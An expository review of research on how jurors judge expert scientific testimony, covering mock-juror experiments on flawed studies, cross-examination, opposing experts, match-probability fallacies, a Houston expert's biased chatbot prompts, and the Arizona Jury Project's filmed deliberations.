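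The amount of information in a trial can also make it difficult for jurors. Irwin Horowitz, Lynne ForsterLee and Ian Brolly examined both this and the technicality of the language in a 1996 experiment. Cooper's team kept the length of the testimony constant, so their results concern language alone. A video of about an hour cannot reproduce the load of a trial lasting weeks. It also gives jurors less time to learn, so it provides little evidence about whether good teaching by the experts would eventually make cues less important.

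Most of the evidence about experts in these studies also comes from individuals who had not yet discussed the case with anyone. Deliberation could make jurors rely more on credentials or less, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. A juror asked to explain her vote might notice that she had relied on the witness's university, and turn to his arguments instead. Jurors who disagreed about the arguments might compare credentials to decide between them. A member who claimed to know some science might also sway the rest.

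Diamond and Casper had 417 of their jurors deliberate in 70 juries and found that discussion tended to raise the damages. Among jurors who received the instructions that most courts use, individual awards averaged about $212,000, while the ten juries with those instructions awarded about $251,000 on average. Of the 60 juries whose discussions the researchers transcribed, only seven calculated an average of their members' figures, and four of those adopted it. So jurors' separate judgments may not predict what they would decide as a jury.

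### A satisfying explanation

In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) compared credentials directly with the quality of the explanation in three experiments, with 1,853 mock jurors in all. In the first two, online participants read about a murder case in which an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door matched the defendant. The researchers varied whether the expert had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, and whether they had processed the sample or only supervised the laboratory. The second and third experiments also varied the expert's gender.

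Earlier findings on gender had conflicted. In one study, female experts had less influence than men when the evidence was complex, and in another they had more. Gittings and colleagues expected jurors to rate women lower, especially on a subject like DNA that people associate with men, but found no consistent disadvantage. In the second experiment, jurors credited the woman with slightly more expertise on the specific case, at 5.8 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale. A doctorate made an expert seem more knowledgeable but did not reliably change verdicts.

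Jurors' satisfaction with the expert's explanation was the only consistent predictor of both perceived expertise and verdicts. In the first experiment, each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a guilty vote, the verdict the expert's evidence supported. But jurors gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation, so some of the association may exist because voting guilty led them to rate the supporting testimony more favourably. The third experiment addressed this by varying how confidently, clearly and fluently the expert gave the explanation.

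The researchers interpret their results to mean that what an expert says matters more than who says it. That is only somewhat reassuring, because Gittings and colleagues define satisfaction as a subjective belief that need not match specialists' judgment. Jurors in the first two experiments also heard from only one DNA expert, so they never had to choose between two satisfying but contradictory explanations. The case was criminal, so they applied the stricter standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

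### The expert who asked for "0% at fault"

Real jurors seldom see direct proof that an expert started from the conclusion his client wanted, but a Houston jury did in August 2026. Gas had exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in 2020, killing three people, and survivors sued 3M, which was responsible for inspecting the gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer to write a report, at $475 an hour and $90,000 in total, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). A lawyer for the survivors noticed that one document looked machine-written, and the engineer then had to hand over 350 pages of his ChatGPT conversations.

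Koebler (2026) reported in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that 3M's own expert had asked a chatbot to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. 3M tried to have him disqualified, but the survivors' lawyers called him to the stand.

These prompts are much better evidence of bias than a high fee. By Goldman's ratio, the engineer's opinion should barely have moved the jury, because an expert who sets out to show that his client is blameless will probably say so whether or not it is true. Jurors would have been right to disregard his opinion, but his conduct did not prove that the gas detectors were badly maintained.

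The jury found 3M 30 percent responsible and awarded 24 plaintiffs $61.5 million, the third verdict against the company over the explosion, according to ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026). Other juries had already reached very different conclusions about the same event. In November 2025, one put 49 percent of the responsibility on 3M, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, National Law Review's *Harris County Jury Awards $118.7 Million in Second Watson Grinding Explosion Trial* (2025). In May 2026, another found that 3M was not responsible at all, as Martínez (2026) reported in *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*. The August trial therefore doesn't show whether the prompts affected the verdict, since the plaintiffs differed from trial to trial and nobody reran that trial without the prompts.

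## Experiments on spotting flawed science and on what helps

Because Cooper's PCB case had no right answer, other psychologists have tested jurors' accuracy by planting flaws in the study an expert describes. Jurors who judge science on its merits should trust the flawed version less than a sound one.

Researchers have often used the same three flaws. A mouse study like the ones in Bob's case can illustrate them:

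- Missing control group: a toxicologist gives PCBs to 100 mice, and eight develop lung tumours. She has no unexposed mice to compare them with. If eight in every 100 mice get these tumours anyway, the PCBs did nothing.
- Confound: she adds 100 unexposed mice, but keeps them in a clean new building while the exposed mice live in a dusty old one. If the exposed mice get more tumours, the dust may be to blame.
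- Experimenter bias: she houses all the mice together, but knows which ones received PCBs when she examines their lungs. She may count a doubtful spot as a tumour in an exposed mouse and dismiss the same spot in an unexposed one.

### Which flaws jurors noticed

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested all three in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* Adults eligible for jury service considered a hostile work environment case, a civil claim by an employee that harassment made the workplace abusive. The plaintiff's expert described an experiment on whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women.

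In the sound version, the researchers randomly assigned men to see either sexualised or ordinary advertisements. A woman who did not know which kind each man had seen then interviewed him. In the version without a control group, every man saw sexualised advertisements. In the confounded version, one woman interviewed all the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference in the men's behaviour might have been a reaction to the interviewer. In the biased version, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen.

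Jurors gave the evidence and the expert lower ratings when the study lacked a control group. They rated the confounded and biased studies about as highly as the sound one. None of the flaws, including the missing control group, affected verdicts.

The result for verdicts is hard to interpret. The jurors had to decide what had happened in one workplace, and a general experiment on advertising could provide only weak evidence about that. A juror who saw that the experiment was worthless could still reasonably believe the plaintiff.

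McAuliff and a colleague later tested the same flaws in a criminal case, in which a girl accused her stepfather of sexual abuse and a defence expert described a study of children's suggestibility. Again, jurors marked the study down only when the control group was missing. But most had noticed the facts that made the other versions unsound. Of those who read the biased version, 90 percent correctly reported that the interviewer knew what results the researchers expected. They remembered this fact but did not understand that it was a reason to trust the study less.

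Lay people do recognise some signs of quality. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, paired fictitious criminal cases with short summaries of memory research. Lay participants had more confidence in a study of about 1,000 people than in one of about 10. They gave no extra credit to replications or to meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, although participants with doctorates did. Neither group gave extra credit for preregistration, in which researchers record their plans in advance. (This may not be a mistake, since preregistered findings in psychology have not reliably proved easier to replicate.)

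None of these features changed how guilty either group thought the suspect was, so even people with research training did not apply their view of the science to the case. But these were brief written exercises without a trial, and general research on memory should perhaps have only a small effect on a judgement about one suspect.

A witness's experience had much more influence in Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues' *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), a study of forensic methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, such as matching fingerprints or bite marks. Jurors gave the evidence more weight when the examiner had a stronger background. Whether the method had been scientifically tested had a small, inconsistent effect in an online experiment and no effect in a realistic jury simulation. This is worrying because an examiner can spend decades using a method that doesn't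 work.

Gatekeeping may also make jurors less watchful. The psychologist Jacqueline Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*, describes an experiment by Schweitzer and Saks in which mock jurors criticised scientific evidence less when they saw it in a trial than when they reviewed it outside one. They may have assumed that a judge would admit only sound evidence.

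### Scepticism and sensitivity

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that some shaky evidence would reach juries. It expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof to guard against such evidence. Researchers have tested these remedies, but a remedy can appear to work when it has only made jurors doubt all the evidence, sound or flawed.

Suppose jurors rate a sound study and a flawed one on a seven-point scale. Before any remedy, they cannot tell the two apart:

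| | Sound study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5 | 5 |
| Remedy that produces scepticism | 3 | 3 |
| Remedy that produces sensitivity | 5 | 3 |

Both remedies lower the rating of the flawed study by two points, so an experimenter who tested only that study would conclude that both had worked. But the remedy that produces scepticism lowers the rating of good science just as much. To tell the two remedies apart, researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the remedy, and many experiments vary only the remedy.

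### Cross-examination

In *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999), students heard an expert on sexual harassment whose research had either good or poor construct validity, meaning how well it measured what it was supposed to measure. For example, counting how often a man interrupts a woman might be a poor measure of sexual harassment. The opposing lawyer asked about either the expert's qualifications or the research methods. Questions about methods did not help students distinguish good research from poor. The students relied instead on cues such as whether other scientists accepted the work.

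Austin and Kovera had more success with a longer and more thorough cross-examination. Their students heard an expert on eyewitness memory whose study either had a control group or lacked one. Students who heard the lawyer question the study's methods rated the sound version as more valid than the flawed one. Those who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated both versions highly. Austin doubted that the result would generalise, because a missing control group is the easiest flaw to recognise and her participants included psychology students who had probably learned about control groups in class.

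She and Kovera then tested 192 mock jurors on harder problems, as summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. A psychologist testified about an intelligence test she had given to children. In the biased version, she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. Under informed questioning, she admitted that this could have made the test invalid. Jurors still did not distinguish the biased test from a properly conducted one, whether a lawyer or the judge asked the questions.

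Questions about the test's reliability (how consistently it gives the same result) did not help either. That failure is less serious, because the psychologist described the less reliable test as average rather than bad, and a juror could reasonably have thought it good enough.

Cross-examination also depends on the lawyer recognising the flaw. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera recounts giving lawyers the sexual harassment research and asking how they would respond. Ninety-five percent said they would try to have the testimony excluded, whether or not the research was sound. They seldom planned questions about flaws in the research design, and they challenged the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. By Goldman's reasoning, jurors can learn nothing from an objection that lawyers are equally likely to raise against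 good and bad research.

Hostile questions can also hurt a witness even when they are baseless. Austin describes an experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) in which a lawyer began by attacking the credibility of an expert in a rape trial. Students then trusted the expert less, even when the expert denied the accusation or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection.

In *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence* (2025), cross-examination about criticisms of firearms evidence made jurors less certain of it. Their confidence did not recover when the expert's own side then pointed out that courts routinely admit such evidence. Jurors may have been right not to be reassured, since routine admission does not show that a method works. But the study did not compare good and bad firearms evidence, so their doubt does not show that they can tell the two apart.

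### Opposing experts

An opposing expert should teach jurors better than a lawyer can, because the expert understands the methods and can explain them without extracting admissions from a hostile witness. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this using a child sexual abuse case in which the first expert's study was either sound or flawed. Jurors then heard no opposing expert, one who criticised the first expert's methods, or one who did not discuss them.

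Austin reports that more jurors gave the verdict favoured by the opposing expert's testimony, whether the first expert's study was sound or flawed. Hearing the methods criticised did not help them identify the flaws. In a toxic tort trial, where the defence expert usually testifies after the plaintiff's, this scepticism would help defendants even when the plaintiff's science was good.

Levett and Kovera (2009) found a little more sensitivity in a sexual harassment case. When the opposing expert criticised the study's methods, jurors rated the study as less valid if it lacked a control group, and thought the expert who relied on it was less competent. The criticism had no such effect on the verdict or on how likely jurors thought it was that the workplace was hostile.

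A second expert can undo what the first one taught jurors. In an experiment by Cutler and Penrod (1995), a single expert on eyewitness memory made jurors pay more attention to how well a witness could see. When another expert disputed the research, jurors became more sceptical of the identification and paid less attention to the viewing conditions. Devenport and Cutler (2004) found that an opposing expert also lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

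One kind of rebuttal did make jurors more sensitive to flaws in an expert's research. According to Kovera's account for the Association for Psychological Science, the opposing expert in Jones and Kovera (2015) used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws and show how they invalidated the other expert's conclusions. Jurors in McAuliff's child abuse case had known that the interviewer expected certain results but had not seen how this undermined the conclusions.

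Mitchell and Garrett found much larger effects in *Battling to a draw* (2021), which used a mock criminal trial with 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. A prosecution expert linked the defendant to a fingerprint. In one condition, a defence expert explained the general risk of error in comparing prints. In the others, the defence expert had examined the print and concluded either that it was unsuitable for comparison or that it was not the defendant's.

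All three rebuttals significantly changed how jurors viewed the prosecution's fingerprint evidence, and Mitchell and Garrett found that the two based on a new examination worked best. The effect also depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. In a press statement from the forensic statistics centre CSAFE, Mitchell argues that challenging the belief that forensic evidence is nearly infallible can be much more effective than restricting how experts phrase their conclusions.

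These results are consistent with Levett and Kovera's. Mitchell and Garrett measured whether a rebuttal could weaken fingerprint evidence, and did not compare a sound match with a flawed one. Levett and Kovera's rebuttals also weakened the first expert's case, but they mostly did not weaken flawed science more than sound science. Lowering everyone's trust is an improvement when people trust the evidence too much to begin with, as they may with fingerprints, but it doesn't help a jury decide which of two epidemiologists is right.

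It may also matter whether the opposing expert reaches a conclusion about the case. A research scientist can testify about a method's foundations and limits without doing so. Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024), in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, set out to study both these "methods experts" and defence examiners who disagree with the prosecution's examiner about whether a bullet came from a particular gun.

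### Competing experts when the answer is known

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, the political scientists Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) tested whether competition between experts makes listeners more accurate. They replaced the court case with maths problems from the SAT, a college admissions test. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers, earning 50 cents for a correct choice and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Some worked alone. Others first heard from two "experts", participants who had been shown the correct answer. One expert gained when the listeners were right and the other when they were wrong, but the listeners did not know which was which.

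Competition alone did not enable people with weak maths scores to do as well as those with strong ones. The gap closed when experts faced a penalty for lying, might have their statements checked, or exchanged reasons for their answers. Small penalties and slim chances of checking could work as well as large ones. But people usually still did worse on difficult problems than on easy ones.

A simple model shows why a penalty might help. Suppose the honest expert always gives the correct answer and the other lies with probability q. If the two agree, the listener knows they are right. If they disagree, a listener who can't do the maths has to guess. The listener's chance of being right is therefore:

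(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

If the dishonest expert always lies, this figure is 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. If a penalty makes that expert lie only 60 percent of the time, the figure rises to 70 percent.

Penalties of this kind would do less in court, where experts can sincerely disagree. An epidemiologist who believes that glyphosate causes lymphoma will say so under any threat of perjury. The results when people exchanged reasons are more relevant, since jurors hear reasons too. They suggest that people who could not have solved a problem alone can sometimes recognise the better of two explanations. But algebra that takes a minute is much easier to explain than a disputed study of 57,000 people, and the remaining gap between easy and difficult problems suggests that explanation has limits.

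### A common mistake with match probabilities

Statistical evidence can mislead jurors even when the experts have done everything properly. Suppose a hair from a crime scene matches the defendant's DNA, and an expert testifies that one person in 1,000 would match. This doesn't mean there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hair came from someone else, but jurors may think it does.

That conclusion is wrong. If 100,000 people could have left the hair, about 100 of them besides the defendant would match by coincidence. Without other evidence, the defendant is one of about 101 people who match, so the chance that the hair is his is about 1 percent, not 99.9 percent. This mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

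Jurors would also be wrong to ignore the match because 100 other people share it. If the other evidence makes it one-third likely that the hair is the defendant's (odds of 1 to 2), the match multiplies those odds by 1,000, to 500 to 1, or a probability of 99.8 percent.

*Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) reviews earlier experiments and reports that participants have fallen for fallacious statistical arguments. But people usually give a DNA match less weight than probability theory prescribes. Schklar and Diamond (1999) found that their participants worried about laboratory error, which can be a good reason for caution. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match for 1 percent of people who do not match, an innocent person's chance of a reported match rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent. A reported match then multiplies the odds by only about 91, and the final probability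 in the example falls to about 98 percent.

Some jurors do adjust to the strength of the statistics. Hans and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors as a group gave more weight to forensic evidence that was more informative, although those who doubted their own ability with statistics did not.

Jurors in toxic tort cases can fall into a version of the prosecutor's fallacy when they hear about statistical significance. They may take a p-value of 0.05 to mean that there is a 5 percent chance that the chemical is harmless. It actually means that if the chemical were harmless, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing an association at least as strong as the one observed.

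### Deliberation

Hans and colleagues also ran one of the more realistic experiments on what jurors learn from an unfamiliar science. They recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, in 2003 and divided them into 60 juries of eight. The jurors watched a videotaped criminal trial in which experts testified about mitochondrial DNA, which most of them had never heard of. Laboratories can often recover it from a few hairs when there is too little ordinary DNA to test, but it identifies people less precisely than ordinary DNA because everyone in the same maternal line shares it.

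The jurors understood the biology moderately well, although some defined mitochondrial DNA incorrectly or made errors in working out what it implied for the case. Comprehension was higher among jurors with more education, and it improved after deliberation. All 60 juries deliberated, so the experiment had no control group of jurors who answered the questions twice without discussion. Some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

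But jurors could well have learned from each other. Of the 480 jurors, 77 reported moderate or substantial job experience in science or mathematics. If the juries were formed at random, about three in four would have had at least one such member. Such jurors may be less common elsewhere, since Wilmington has a large chemical industry.

Jurors who understand the evidence better do not necessarily choose better between experts. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested that choice by giving mock jurors one expert with strong research and one with weak research. They counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the expert with the stronger research. Every juror heard a cross-examination about matters such as credentials, and half also heard the lawyer expose flaws in the weaker research.

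Individual jurors were more accurate, and more sensitive to the difference between the experts, when they heard about the flaws. The same was true of jurors with a high need for cognition, a personality trait measured by asking people how much they enjoy thinking hard. These results are more encouraging about cross-examination than those of most earlier experiments, and here the effect extended to verdicts. But the lawyer had real flaws to expose, so the experiment does not show what jurors would do if a skilful lawyer made sound research look equally bad.

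Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with the same limitation. In it, 55 students heard a civil trial with one good and one poor expert, and half heard both experts cross-examined. Austin reports that cross-examination made the poor expert less credible. However, the lawyer attacked the poor expert's methods and the good expert's credibility, so students never heard anyone criticise the methods of good research.

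Salerno and colleagues unexpectedly found that juries were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when the members who already favoured the stronger expert talked more about credentials and similar cues, relative to the science, during deliberation. The researchers think these members used credentials as a simpler argument to persuade people whom the scientific argument had not convinced. If so, a transcript full of remarks about an expert's university would not prove that the jury had ignored the science. The cues would also have helped only because the people using them already favoured the stronger expert. Jurors who favoured the weaker expert could presumably use the same tactic.

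### Instructions, notes, tutorials and neutral experts

The Supreme Court's remaining safeguard, instructions on the burden of proof, covers how sure jurors must be but not how to judge a study. Many jurors do not understand even these instructions. Austin cites a survey in which fewer than a third of jurors in criminal cases knew which side had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Rewriting instructions in plain words improves comprehension.

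Judges could also teach jurors about evidence through instructions. Experimenters have tried this with the Telfaire instruction, a standard warning about the reliability of eyewitnesses. Austin describes an experiment by Ramirez, Zemba and Geiselman (1996) in which jurors who heard the instruction before the evidence became more sensitive to how well the witness had been able to see, while jurors who heard it afterwards became more sceptical whatever the viewing conditions. In a follow-up experiment, the instruction only made jurors more sceptical. Together, these results give judges only a weak reason to explain control groups and confounds before the experts testify. When Austin reviewed the field in 2013, nobody had published a test of instructions on scientific validity.

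Notes help with memory, which was not the main difficulty in McAuliff's child abuse case. A juror could write down that the interviewer knew what results to expect and still not see why that matters. Memory is a bigger problem in a trial that lasts for weeks, especially when the jurors have no transcript, as in Hardeman's trial, so notes would probably help more there than short experiments suggest.

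A tutorial addresses understanding more directly. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett found in 1986 that training in research methods helped lay people reason about everyday problems. A judge could show jurors a short lesson before the experts testify, perhaps using examples unrelated to the case so that neither side gains an advantage. Jones and Kovera's visual demonstration is encouraging, but it concerned the disputed study itself. A juror who had learned about confounds in general would still have to find the one in the testimony.

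A court-appointed expert could point out the flaw. In 1997, Justice Stephen Breyer encouraged judges to appoint scientists to help them screen evidence, and a judge could also let such an expert testify to the jury. Jurors would not have to wonder which side was paying the expert, but they might defer to the expert instead of reasoning about the merits. That may be an acceptable tradeoff if most scientists agree and the expert reports their view, but when respected scientists are divided, the judge's choice of expert could decide the case.

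### Applying the results to toxic tort and medical trials

None of the planted-flaw experiments described above involved a toxic chemical or a medical treatment. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez used a workplace harassment case, as did Kovera and colleagues in 1999 and Levett and Kovera in 2009. The studies of child abuse, fingerprints, firearms and mitochondrial DNA concerned crimes. Jurors in criminal cases apply a stricter standard of proof than jurors in civil cases. General scepticism of the prosecution's evidence does less harm under that standard, because the law treats wrongful convictions as worse than wrongful acquittals. Under the preponderance standard used in civil cases, errors against either side count as almost equally bad.

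Expert evidence also matters more in a toxic tort case than in a harassment case, where jurors can base their verdict on what the employees say happened. A plaintiff who blames a chemical for his cancer usually cannot win without an expert on causation, so a juror who spots a serious flaw in that expert's research has a strong reason to change her verdict. The lack of any effect on verdicts in McAuliff's harassment case may therefore understate how much jurors in a toxic tort trial would act on flaws they notice.

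The flaws that jurors miss are a greater concern. The one flaw they reliably recognise is a missing comparison group, and experts in a chemical case seldom disagree about that because both sides normally know they need one. They argue about confounds, such as Bob's smoking, and about biased or inaccurate measurement, as the experts did in Hardeman's trial. His jurors had far longer than any mock juror to learn about these problems, and could learn from experts on both sides who understood them.

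## Recorded deliberations and interviews with real jurors

Real jurors, unlike mock jurors, often have days to learn from the experts, with the plaintiff and the defendant in front of them. But courts have almost never let researchers listen to real jurors deliberate. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago audiotaped several civil juries for the first major American study of juries. Diamond (2006) recounts in *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* that someone played one of the tapes at a judicial conference, and that the uproar led to the law against recording federal juries.

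### Fifty juries on video

Arizona made the exception to test a controversial rule. In 1995 the state began letting civil jurors discuss the evidence during breaks in the trial, as long as they were all present and did not decide the case early. Judges had traditionally told jurors not to talk about the case until the end. Supporters of the new rule hoped that jurors would correct each other's misunderstandings before these affected how they heard later witnesses. Opponents feared that jurors would make up their minds before the defence had presented its case. In 1998 the Arizona Supreme Court approved an experiment in Tucson and allowed Diamond's team to film the juries.

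Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) report in *Juror Questions During Trial* that they could film jurors only if the judge, jurors, lawyers and parties in a case all consented. The court promised strict confidentiality and barred lawyers from using the tapes in an appeal. More than 95 percent of jurors agreed, but many lawyers and litigants did not, and the team could film the jury in only 22 percent of eligible trials. Two cameras near the ceiling of the jury room recorded whenever at least two jurors were there. Jurors knew about the cameras and may have behaved better because of them, although they still said and did things they presumably would not have wanted the judge or the parties to see.

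Most of the 50 trials in the Arizona Jury Project were ordinary injury cases. Twenty-six concerned motor vehicles, 17 concerned other injuries or wrongs, four concerned medical malpractice and three concerned contracts. The median award was $25,500. The team left out trials that the court expected to last more than twelve days. Experts testified in person in 43 trials, but both sides called experts in only 24. The project is therefore good evidence of how juries handle a doctor's opinion about a sore neck, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle a long dispute over epidemiology like the one in Hardeman's trial.

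To test the discussion rule, judges told some juries, chosen at random, that they could talk about the evidence during breaks, and told the rest to wait. Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, in *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, examined whether talking early affected jurors' recall of the evidence, the length of deliberations and the verdicts. During deliberations, jurors who had been told to wait brought up 15.9 percent of the questions they had put to witnesses, compared with 8.9 percent for jurors who could talk earlier. The second group had already discussed some of their questions during the breaks, so the rule seems to have moved part of the deliberation to earlier in the trial.

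Fifty trials are too few to detect anything but a large effect on verdicts. Plaintiffs won 65 percent of the injury cases. At that rate, if the researchers had split the trials evenly, the two groups' win rates would have had to differ by about 26 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. In an earlier Arizona experiment that relied on questionnaires, allowing early discussion made no difference to how often judges agreed with the verdict. This is some evidence that early discussion does not badly distort verdicts, but it doesn't show that it makes them more accurate.

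### What jurors asked the experts

Arizona also lets jurors submit unsigned written questions for witnesses. The judge discusses each question with the lawyers and asks it if the rules of evidence allow. In a national survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, judges had permitted juror questions in only 15 percent of state trials and 11 percent of federal ones. The Arizona jurors may therefore have understood the experts better than most jurors do. In a field experiment covering 160 trials in 33 states, jurors who could ask questions rated themselves as better informed, though self-ratings do not test comprehension.

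The 50 Arizona juries submitted 829 questions, and judges allowed witnesses to answer 76 percent of them. These questions are unusually good evidence of how jurors think, because jurors wrote them during the trial, before they had a verdict to justify. Jurors submitted 257 questions for the 122 experts who testified in person. Only 15 of these, or 5.8 percent, were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, according to Hans.

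Some jurors wanted an explanation. One asked a psychologist what "reasonable psychological probability" meant. Others challenged the expert's reasoning. One asked, "What is the basis for your determination that the nerve was permanently damaged?" Another reminded an engineer that he did not know the injured man's weight or sitting position, and asked, "how can you be sure he hit his shoulder?"

In a malpractice case, a juror asked an expert what else could have caused the damage and why those causes were less plausible. A doctor making a differential diagnosis has to answer the same question. It also resembles asking about confounds in a study, and the mock jurors in McAuliff's experiments failed to treat confounds as a problem. People may find it easier to think of other causes for one person's injury than for a difference between two groups in a study.

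Diamond and colleagues interpret the questions as evidence that jurors took the central route to persuasion, meaning that they examined the experts' arguments. They argue that jurors taking the peripheral route would have asked the experts nothing or asked only about credentials. The questions show that at least some jurors were trying to reason on the merits.

But the low number of questions about credentials doesn't tell us how much credentials influenced the verdict. Experts usually begin their testimony by describing their training and experience, as Diamond and colleagues acknowledge, so jurors have little left to ask. A juror who chose between two doctors entirely by the prestige of their hospitals would not need to submit a question.

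Jurors also asked more than half the experts no questions. Some of these experts may have been clear, or unimportant to the case, and jurors did ask more questions of the witnesses whom the judge considered crucial. But jurors would also have asked nothing if they had deferred to an expert or stopped following the testimony. In the published counts, experts were 31 percent of the live witnesses and received 31 percent of the questions, which does not support Diamond and Salerno's statement that experts received a disproportionate number.

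One or two curious members might also have written most of a jury's questions. In one trial, the same juror probably wrote eight of the ten questions that the researchers classified as argumentative, meaning that the juror was trying to prove a point. Such questions made up only 8.3 percent of the total.

### Checking one source against another

In the largest category, 42 percent of all the questions, jurors tried to check a witness's claims against something else, which Diamond and colleagues call cross-checking. Jurors asked about safety codes, the damage to the cars and how a plaintiff had behaved since the accident. They trusted X-rays and scans more than tests that depend on the patient's cooperation, such as measuring how far she can turn her neck. One juror asked what test, apart from the patient's "say so", had established that she had migraines.

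Goldman's argument about independent evidence supports this approach. A doctor who bases a diagnosis on what the patient reports adds little to the patient's testimony, because the doctor would probably have reached the same diagnosis if the patient were exaggerating. A scan adds more because it could have contradicted the patient's account. Jurors can rely too heavily on scans, since some real injuries do not appear on them, but at least one juror asked whether a scan could reveal soft-tissue damage.

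Cross-checking can also leave jurors dependent on an expert. In one malpractice trial, the plaintiff said that a medical procedure had damaged a nerve and partly paralysed him. His expert agreed, while the defence expert blamed an infection or another ailment. A juror asked how soon paralysis would appear after nerve damage, and the defence expert said it would appear immediately. The jurors discussed this answer three times, along with the plaintiff's other activities, concluded that something other than the treatment had caused the paralysis, and found for the defendant.

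These jurors could not resolve the medical dispute directly, so they turned it into a question about timing, which they could resolve. But their reasoning depended on a defence expert's claim that paralysis would be immediate, which they seem to have accepted on his word. Jurors can therefore reason carefully about the merits while deferring to an expert on a premise they have no means of checking.

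### Inside the jury room

The recordings show that jurors knew the experts were being paid. Diamond and Salerno report that jurors considered both credentials and content when deciding how far to rely on an expert. In an earlier article that Hans quotes, Diamond similarly described jurors as "actively engaged with the content" and trying to work out whether the testimony was accurate.

Some of the exchanges were perceptive. In another malpractice case, an expert testified that the doctor should have prescribed a particular drug. A juror asked how quickly it would have worked, and later told the others that the expert had said almost immediately. Another juror replied that they had no way of knowing whether it would have worked at all. The second juror saw that a drug can act quickly in general and still fail to save a particular patient. Jurors in toxic tort cases have to make a similar distinction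 between general and specific causation.

Jurors also compared medical claims with what they could see. In one trial, the plaintiff had said she might need to get up and walk around. The American Bar Foundation's *How Civil Juries Really Decide Cases* (2007), an account of a seminar at which Diamond presented the project, quotes a juror saying she "sat like a rock". This observation did not depend on any paid witness, but it could easily mislead. The plaintiff may have sat still despite being in pain to avoid disturbing the trial, and jurors who raised the point only in deliberations gave no doctor a chance to comment on it.

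Most of what jurors said favoured neither side, and they spent much of their time working out what had happened. When the discussion heavily favoured one side, the judge had usually also thought that the evidence clearly favoured that side. According to Diamond and Salerno, jurors also addressed and corrected about half of the questions and misstatements about the law during deliberations. Jurors may find scientific mistakes harder to correct, because they can reread the judge's written instructions on the law but usually have no written version of what an expert said.

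Other researchers cannot check these descriptions because, according to the ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*, Diamond's team had to agree that nobody else would ever see the tapes. The team also changed details in the published examples to protect the people involved. The team's classification of the questions is fairly reliable, since members who coded the same questions separately usually agreed. But an outside researcher more sceptical of juries might have quoted different exchanges, or noticed more occasions when jurors misunderstood an expert.

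Even with open access to the tapes, researchers could not tell from them how often the juries were right, because jurors can discuss a mistaken expert's evidence as thoughtfully as a sound expert's.

### Jurors who know the subject

Many American courts no longer exempt people from jury service because of their occupation, so a nurse may help decide a malpractice case and an engineer a case about a car crash. Diamond's team called such jurors embedded experts. In questionnaires after the Arizona trials, 20 percent of jurors said their background gave them knowledge or expertise relevant to the case. Some gave weak grounds, such as being a parent or a driver. But 13 percent of jurors cited their work, and the researchers identified another 10 percent with a relevant occupation, according to the American Bar Foundation. Together, these two groups make up nearly two people on an average jury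 of eight.

These jurors can explain terms that the witnesses left unclear, and neither side is paying them. But their experience can also be wrong or out of date, and the parties have no opportunity to correct them. A nurse on the jury does not have to show that she is qualified, no lawyer cross-examines her, and the judge never hears what she tells the other jurors.

Diamond reported that jurors who claimed expertise from their work were comparatively unlikely to offer information favouring only one party. This bears on the concern that a juror with relevant knowledge might act as an extra witness for one side. Her team later argued that judges should not exclude such jurors, partly because excluding them would make juries less diverse.

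The other jurors have to decide whether to trust the nurse, a smaller version of their problem with the expert witnesses, but they can question her for as long as they like and ask her to explain in ordinary language. In the article that Hans quotes, Diamond reports that the jurors who seemed to understand the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

Confident or high-status people may be better at seeming to understand evidence, whether or not they do. Diamond and Salerno report that in Diamond and Casper's price-fixing experiment, better-educated jurors participated more and had more influence, but jurors who understood the testimony better also had more influence, independent of their education. So the mock juries gave some weight to actual comprehension as well as to status.

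Status mattered on the Arizona juries too. Men were more than twice as likely as women to become the foreperson, who leads the discussion, and people with professional or managerial jobs were two and a half times as likely as others. Forepersons talked about twice as much as the average juror. But they did not control the result, since other members were the first to propose 70 percent of the outcomes the juries adopted.

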